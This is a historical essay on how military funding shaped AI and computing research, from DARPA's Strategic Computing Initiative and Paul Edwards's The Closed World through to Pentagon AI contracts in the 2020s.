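Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about ten feet high. A video camera on the front fed images to a University of Maryland program that looked for the edges of the road and calculated a line down the middle. A second program compared this line with earlier ones and substituted a guess if the new one looked wrong. A third steered. In May 1985 the vehicle followed a kilometer of paved road near Denver in just under 18 minutes, a slow walking pace. That November,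 with a laser range finder added, it passed a test that required it to reach 10 kilometers an hour on straight stretches and handle a sharp curve. In 1986 it reached 20 kilometers an hour on a longer course, according to the Good Science Project, an American group concerned with research funding. The group's history of the three applications draws heavily on Roland and Shiman. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle chose its own route across open country and drove around bushes, gullies and rocks.

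These demonstrations made the system look more dependable than it was. Its performance changed from day to day with the angle of the sun. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles disrupted it. One program worked only on flat ground and another failed on curves. Ornstein and the other critics had predicted this kind of failure, and it occurred on a private test track without any enemy interference.

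The schedule made matters worse. DARPA had moved the first demonstration up by six months, to May 1985, but two of the university and industry groups meant to supply new vision methods did not get their contracts until August. Martin Marietta had to buy standard parts and write software that would pass the next test. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on roads but not in a parking lot. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, was worried enough to fund a second vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there could use the vehicle, a converted van called Navlab, to try risky ideas slowly and without an audience.

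In late 1987 a review panel met to consider the next phase. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven." DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few accepted. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and the test bed alone would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year. The Army still did not want the vehicle. One officer complained that something so huge and slow, and painted white, would make an easy target. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988.

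Kahn's objection to fixed targets looks well founded here, since the deadlines pushed engineers away from the new research that the vehicle was meant to use. But the vehicle also helped raise DARPA's annual spending on computer vision from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. Ohlander, who had thought the goals ambitious, accepted that testing on a real road would expose the weaknesses of laboratory methods sooner.

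### The Pilot's Associate

Unlike the Army, the Air Force wanted its machine, the Pilot's Associate. It was to be an electronic crew member made up of five expert systems, one each to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's equipment, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot, who could give it simple spoken commands. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft led two teams and paid half the costs themselves because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

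In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's version diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computing for 30 minutes of flight took 180 minutes, but the team had not used the fastest machines available, and the planners had always counted on parallel computers arriving around 1990 to make up the difference.

The main obstacles were in the software. Each expert system had its own goal, so the pilot could get contradictory advice. Lockheed's engineers dealt with this by having the software infer what the pilot was trying to do and choose advice to match. They had no such solution for air combat, where the system had to recognize an opponent's maneuver and predict where both aircraft would end up. In 1991 the Air Force's program manager, Carl Lizza, and its chief engineer, Sheila Banks, wrote that the design had often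 required technology that did not exist, including ways to reason under uncertainty and to verify that an expert system was correct. The program failed to produce an assistant that the Air Force put into service, but Lizza and Banks pointed out that it was meant to spur the development of new technology, and by that standard exposing the gaps was useful.

### Battle management, speech and expert systems

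The Navy's projects went best. One was for the Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor, where DARPA set up a test room next to the operations center in 1985 and supplied it with the same data the staff received. Officers tried each version and told the programmers what was wrong with it. The first expert system tracked which ships were ready and helped reassign them when something changed. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 it could do in 90 minutes planning work that used to take 15 hours, and that the fleet put it into regular use.

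Carnegie Mellon developed a second naval system, for use aboard ship, from work Allen Newell's group began in the 1970s. It went to sea in 1986, although it could not yet keep up with events. Most of the university's researchers had no security clearances, so they wrote their programs using invented data and delivered a new version twice a year. A third project, AirLand Battle Management, was for the Army.

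The naval systems had an easier task than the vehicle or the cockpit assistant because they worked with orderly records of ships and supplies, a person checked the results, and a delay of a few minutes did no harm. Their users also wanted them and shaped them from the start. This suggests that military direction helped when it came from people with a definite problem, and did the most damage when DARPA had to guess who would use a system and what for.

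Speech recognition also met its targets. By 1987 a Carnegie Mellon system recognized 1,000 words with more than 90 percent accuracy, as fast as a person spoke them. Harpy had matched that vocabulary in 1976, but only with a restricted grammar. Faster computers accounted for part of the improvement. BBN's program answered questions typed in English and knew about 4,500 words, including naval terms. The staff at Pearl Harbor used it to query their database.

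General-purpose expert systems did much worse. DARPA paid two young companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to write a software framework for any expert system, so that application builders would only have to add the rules. The companies tried to include every technique other researchers were developing. Roland concludes that they failed and that the software never took a form the applications could use.

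### From AI to high-performance computing

Money grew tighter after 1985, when Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that stopped the growth of the defense budget. In November 1987, the New York University mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the office that had succeeded IPTO. He cut AI funding deeply because he thought expert systems were clever programming and did not lead toward general machine intelligence. He also believed that DARPA should wait for technologies that were about to advance quickly, and he did not think AI was one of them.

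Parallel computing had stronger support. Stephen Squires, who had managed that part of the initiative from the start, wanted machines hundreds or thousands of times faster than existing ones, and several of the designs he funded worked. DARPA's managers gradually rebuilt the program around such machines and renamed it high-performance computing. They replaced the goal of machine intelligence with "grand challenges," scientific problems that required enormous amounts of calculation. By 1993 the Strategic Computing Initiative had disappeared as a separate program.

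Schwartz made this change because of his scientific judgment about which research was promising, not because of military need. Licklider had made a similar judgment when he chose time-sharing. The AI researchers had as little power to overrule Schwartz's decision as they had over funding decisions in 1975.

### Did the parts connect?

Roland judges the initiative by its own central idea, that chips, computers, software and applications would advance together, each contributing to the others. He finds that it failed by that standard. It had technical successes, but the parts did not connect and machine intelligence never arrived. Much of the evidence concerns management. Kahn kept the plan in his head, and he and Conway disagreed over who ran the program. In 1985 Ohlander drafted a scheme under which one contractor in each field would assemble everyone else's results into a working system.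 DARPA chose the contractors but never formally adopted the scheme, and Kahn left that autumn.

The verdict is slightly too harsh on the work itself, though it is fair as a judgment of the plan. BBN's language program moved from research into daily use at Pearl Harbor, and speech recognition benefited from the faster computers, as DARPA had planned in its pyramid. These links were exceptions that depended on particular groups that already worked well together, and nothing in DARPA's organization ensured that others would form.

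The program's defenders cite DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, more often than any other success. It helped military planners schedule the movement of troops and cargo. DARPA rushed it into use during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990–91, when the United States was moving forces to Saudi Arabia. Planners could then revise a transport plan in hours instead of days or weeks.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook attributes to DARPA the claim that DART alone repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in thirty years. DART was plainly useful, but the claim is unproven. DARPA was judging its own investment, and the textbook gives no calculation. The savings depend on a guess about what the deployment would have cost without DART. The spending depends on what counts as AI. Licklider's figure up to 1975 was $50 million, but the Strategic Computing Initiative alone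 cost twenty times that, and much of it went on chips and computers.

DART was also not among the machines Cooper had pitched to Congress. The Pentagon's review panel suggested logistics as an application in 1984, after the program had started. Kahn had argued that nobody could predict what the research would be good for, and DART supports his view more than it supports the plan.

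## Paul Edwards's The Closed World and the case that the Cold War shaped AI's ideas

In *The Closed World*, Edwards also considers where scientists' reasons for their research choices came from. He argues that AI researchers chose problems freely but still thought about them in terms that came from military work. His argument is therefore compatible with Licklider choosing time-sharing and Schwartz cutting expert systems for scientific reasons, even though both decisions look like evidence that scientists ran the research.

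### Closed worlds and cyborgs

Edwards took the phrase "closed world" from the literary critic Sherman Hawkins, who used it for Shakespeare plays set inside a castle or a walled city, where the typical plot is a siege. The opposite is a "green world" of forests and magic, as in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), Edwards applied the idea to American politics after 1945. In *Eindämmung*, Edwards's later German summary of the book, the Cold War world is closed in three senses. Americans saw the communist countries as a sealed society that they had to contain. They thought the capitalist countries needed an unbroken shield. And they treated every local conflict as part of a single global struggle.

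Edwards uses "closed-world discourse" to mean the language, machines and practices that supported the vision of centrally controlled, automated global power. He follows the philosopher Michel Foucault in using "discourse" to cover more than talk, so a SAGE center belongs to it as much as a presidential speech does. Computers had three roles in this discourse at once. They were tools for tracking bombers, metaphors that encouraged people to picture world politics as a system experts could manage, and political symbols of total oversight and exact control. Edwards argues that a history of the tools makes sense only if it includes the other two roles.

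Edwards also describes a second discourse, cyborg discourse, in which people speak of computers as minds and minds as computers. It includes AI, the psychology of information processing, hacker culture and science fiction. Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded the theory of computation, predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Edwards thinks Turing was right, and that this new way of speaking changed how people understood themselves.

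Edwards links the money to the ideas through mutual orientation, the two-way process he found at SAGE, in which scientists showed their sponsors new techniques and the sponsors pointed them toward applications. Scientists who had worked on weapons during the Second World War kept military problems in mind afterward, and military grants strengthened the habit. In another of his examples, weather forecasting, the Navy and the Air Force helped pay for von Neumann's group at Princeton, which wanted to understand the atmosphere, though some generals hoped to control it. In 1950 the group used ENIAC to make the first computer forecasts, and each 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours of computing.

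Edwards concedes that this process mostly produced general directions, and that the link between a grant and any military use was often very loose. This makes his view harder to refute with the testimony from Licklider's office. Edwards could still be right about the direction of the field even though Feigenbaum could change problems halfway through the year without anyone objecting.

### How SAGE succeeded politically

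In a statement for the Computer History Museum, Edwards wrote that SAGE's engineers developed both the machines and a vision of automated command. The Whirlwind group's unsolicited 1948 plan for military computing supports this. But Forrester recalled in the Concord Free Public Library's *Dr. Jay Forrester* that Perry Crawford, of the Navy's Special Devices Center, helped inspire the idea of using computers to handle the flow of information in combat. Crawford worked for the sponsor, so the idea was less purely academic than Edwards suggests. It is still a good example of mutual orientation, since a Navy official and an MIT engineer worked it out together.

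Edwards accepts that SAGE would probably have failed in a war. Speaking at the Computer Museum History Center, he argued that it succeeded in other ways, by helping to build the computer industry, giving the public a reason to believe in air defense, and turning the Air Force from a skeptic into the military's leading advocate of computers. He compared it with the Ground Observer Corps, a volunteer program of the early 1950s. At its peak, 305,000 people took turns watching the sky from 8,000 posts. They reported birds and civilian aircraft as Soviet bombers, and commanders ignored their reports. Edwards thought the corps existed to show the public that the government was doing something.

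Edwards also credits SAGE with a lasting belief that technology could solve the problem of nuclear war, and regards Reagan's missile defense plan as the same project with different weapons. This influence is much harder to establish than SAGE's effect on the Air Force. Reagan's plan was popular, but people who feared a nuclear attack had reason to want a defense against it whether or not they had heard of SAGE.

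### Igloo White

Edwards opens the book with Operation Igloo White, which the Air Force ran from 1967 to 1972 at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year. It was meant to stop supplies from moving down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the communist route through southern Laos to South Vietnam. Thousands of sensors lay along the trail, disguised as twigs, jungle plants and animal droppings. They could detect truck engines, body heat and the smell of urine.

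When a sensor picked something up, a white "worm" moved across a map grid on a screen at the Infiltration Surveillance Center in Thailand. IBM computers calculated the worm's direction and speed, and the center radioed coordinates to F-4 jets on night patrol. The jets' computers steered them to the right square of the map. The center's computers could also release the bombs while the pilot watched. The process normally took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

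The Air Force said it had destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. A Senate report in 1971 pointed out that the kills claimed for the previous year far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. Daytime flights rarely found the wrecks. The people on the trail had learned to play recordings of trucks and set out bags of urine, which drew the bombs onto empty jungle. The historian Roy Rosenzweig, in *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers* (1998), adds that even if the claims had been true, the Air Force would have been spending $100,000 to destroy trucks and supplies worth a few thousand. The operation lost 300 to 400 aircraft and drove 13,000 civilians from their homes. In 1972 the communists still brought tanks and artillery into South Vietnam for a major offensive.

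Edwards saw Igloo White as a small-scale example of the closed world. Its operators knew the trail only as marks on a screen, and the Air Force measured success by what happened to those marks. The case is very strong evidence about military uses of computers but much weaker evidence about AI, because nothing in Igloo White learned or reasoned. Edwards needs a separate argument to connect command centers to theories of the mind.

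### From battlefield noise to the mind as an information processor

Edwards's argument starts in the Second World War, when the armed forces wanted to automate tasks in which people made mistakes and to fit people more closely into weapons. Engineers designing an anti-aircraft gun had to treat the gunner as one of its parts, and psychologists improving a radio link had to treat the listener as a receiver with a measurable error rate.

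Licklider was one of these psychologists. During the war he worked at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory, which tried to reduce the effect of noise on battlefield communications. Edwards traces Licklider's later interest in people and computers to that work. Licklider's 1960 paper, which mentions a battlefield commander and compares experiments on speech heard through noise, fits this reading. As late as 1978, Licklider and a colleague called military command and communications prime uses for computer networks.

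Once researchers described people and machines in the same terms, such as signals, noise and feedback, their theories no longer depended on whether the system was a brain or a circuit. Edwards calls these theories of intelligence, language and thought "device-independent". The digital computer then offered a complete model of such a theory, with symbols in a memory and a program of rules for changing them. On this view, the mind is also a program, which AI researchers are trying to write.

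Newell and Simon fit the account even better than Licklider does, because an air defense project supplied part of the idea behind their AI work as well as paying them. In the early 1950s Newell was at RAND, helping to simulate an air defense center so that psychologists could study how its crews worked together. He used a card-driven calculator to print imitation radar maps. Simon, a consultant there, later said that he had thought of such machines as producing numbers, and that watching one print points on a map helped him see that a computer could manipulate symbols of any kind. The two went on to write the Logic Theorist with Cliff Shaw, a RAND programmer. It proved theorems in logic and is often called the first AI program.

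Many AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s worked in "microworlds", small simulated settings such as a table of toy blocks, where the program had a full list of the objects and rules. In the last step of his argument, Edwards compares these microworlds to the SAGE screen, which also made the world calculable by leaving most of it out. He writes that this kind of AI "constructed minds as miniature closed worlds" (quoted in Talbott 1997).

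The likeness is real, but it does not show that one caused the other. A researcher with a slow computer and little memory would have needed a small, tidy problem no matter who funded the work. The wartime laboratories and the RAND simulation are better evidence, because in both cases the same people did the military work and developed the theory.

### The reviewers' objections

Jon Guice, in a short notice for Westwick's *Selected Bibliography* (1997), welcomed the book as a counterweight to histories of computing that covered little outside the laboratory. Talbott, who edited a newsletter on technology and society, also admired it but thought its story began too late. Mathematicians and logicians had been building self-contained abstract systems, such as Turing's 1936 theory of computation, long before SAGE. Talbott saw the Air Force's screens as one more product of this old habit of abstraction.

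Edwards could fairly answer that the abstract idea of a computing machine existed before the war, but someone had to build the machines, pay people to use them and give psychologists a reason to describe a radio operator as an information channel. That answer makes the military one cause among several, a weaker claim than some of the book's language suggests.

Rosenzweig is more critical. He accepts that the military paid for computing and expected something in return, but complains that Edwards never makes clear how computing would look today without defense funding, and spends more effort on how computers supported Cold War thinking than on how that thinking shaped the machines. Edwards does claim that digital computers displaced analog ones because they suited centralized command, not because they were inherently better. The evidence for this is mixed. Forrester had given up analog equipment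 for the sake of speed years before he worked on continental air defense. But a partly analog air defense scheme remained a serious alternative to SAGE for some years, so speed alone did not decide the choice between digital and analog.

Rosenzweig also thinks Edwards neglects the people in and around the laboratories who rejected the closed world. In December 1968, fifty senior MIT faculty members signed a statement that the government's conduct in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its judgment. ARPA funded the hackers of MIT's AI laboratory, who believed information should circulate freely. One of them, Richard Stallman, campaigned against passwords on the laboratory's computer, and the Defense Department threatened to cut the machine off from the ARPANET because anyone could walk in and use it. Some defense officials had distrusted the ARPANET from the start because it would let subordinates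 send messages without their commanders' approval.

These cases show that military money did not produce military attitudes. They are weaker evidence against Edwards's argument about the mind, because a hacker who hated the war could still think of the brain as a computer. Edwards counts hacker culture as part of cyborg discourse for that reason. Rosenzweig says in a note that he does not discuss the book's material on AI and cyborg discourse, which is where Edwards writes about hackers.

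### The perceptron and the Fifth Generation

Answering Rosenzweig's question about what would have been different requires comparisons, and one can be found within the American military. In the late 1950s the Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It was an early neural network and a rival to the symbolic AI of Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy, whose programs followed explicit rules.

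In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold and "no" otherwise. After each wrong output, a training procedure raises or lowers the weights of the active inputs. In 1958 Rosenblatt demonstrated a simulated perceptron that learned, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right without a programmed rule for doing so.

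So the armed forces did not single out symbolic AI as the kind of machine intelligence that suited them, since the Navy funded its rival while Newell and Simon were drawing on Air Force money through RAND. This does not show that the two approaches competed on equal terms. ARPA's much larger grants in the 1960s went mainly to laboratories committed to symbolic AI, and in 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple perceptrons could not perform certain tasks. Defense money may well have helped one approach grow faster without determining which approaches existed.

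The perceptron also exposes a weakness in Edwards's frame. Rosenblatt's machine and the Logic Theorist both depicted the brain as an information processor, so Edwards can include both in cyborg discourse. But if cyborg discourse covers two opposed theories of intelligence, it does not explain why AI researchers preferred one of them.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a civilian program that made much the same technical bets as DARPA, so a government in 1981 could evidently want such machines without needing them for air defense. The project's main programming method, which treats a program as a set of logical statements, came from university research in Marseille and Edinburgh.

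This was not an independent experiment, though, because Japan's planners had read twenty years of American research, much of it paid for by ARPA. The comparison shows that by the 1980s the ideas could spread without military sponsors, but not whether anyone would have had them in the same form, or as early, without Pentagon funding.

### Pentagon grant calls, 2007–2023

Researchers still use a version of Edwards's frame. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied how the Defense Department asks universities for AI research. Suchman had criticized the Strategic Computing plan forty years earlier. The three downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, and discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents. They made these searchable, grouped calls that recurred from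 year to year, and used a statistical model to sort passages into forty topics, then chose documents to read closely.

Widder and colleagues found that calls for "basic" research regularly named military applications, although the Defense Department defines such research as having no specific application in mind. A fellowship for "blue sky" ideas required the work to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges suggested that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. They also describe a recurring pattern in which a call praises a technology's progress, mentions a remaining problem and presents it as a reason for more funding. They call the overall relationship "mutual enlistment". As in Edwards's mutual orientation, researchers' interests influence what the military asks for and are in turn reshaped into proposals that fit its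 requests.

The study covers requests for proposals, but not which proposals won or what the winners did with the money. Its three authors present their reading as indicative, not as a survey of the whole collection. ARPA's history gives another reason for caution, since the military justifications its staff wrote in the early 1970s revealed little about the research. Modern requests for proposals are better evidence of influence than those justifications in one respect, because applicants read them before deciding what to propose.

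### Today's AI companies

The first problem with comparing the Cold War laboratories to today's AI companies is that their money comes from different sources. In 1950, by Flamm's estimates, which Edwards cites, the government spent more than three times as much on computer research as industry did. For 2024 the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing, and DARPA's budget for all fields of research was about $4 billion. Private investors put more than $100 billion into American AI companies that year. The totals are not exactly comparable, since investors' money also pays for marketing and the Pentagon buys some AI inside larger weapons programs, but private investment was more than fifty times the Pentagon's AI request, a gap large enough to allow for these differences.

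Control over the direction of the work has also shifted toward the companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all built general-purpose models for paying customers before the Pentagon gave each of them a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025. In 2019, an advisory board had already held up the big technology companies as an inspiration to the Defense Department. Orientation is still mutual, because a company that wants military customers has to adapt its products to them. But these companies could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, while Forrester's project in 1949 could not have lasted long without a military sponsor.

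Universities are closer to Forrester's position. Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon built up one of ARPA's main AI laboratories, gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. Its computer scientists distinguish weapons research from other military work, and they don't count an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.
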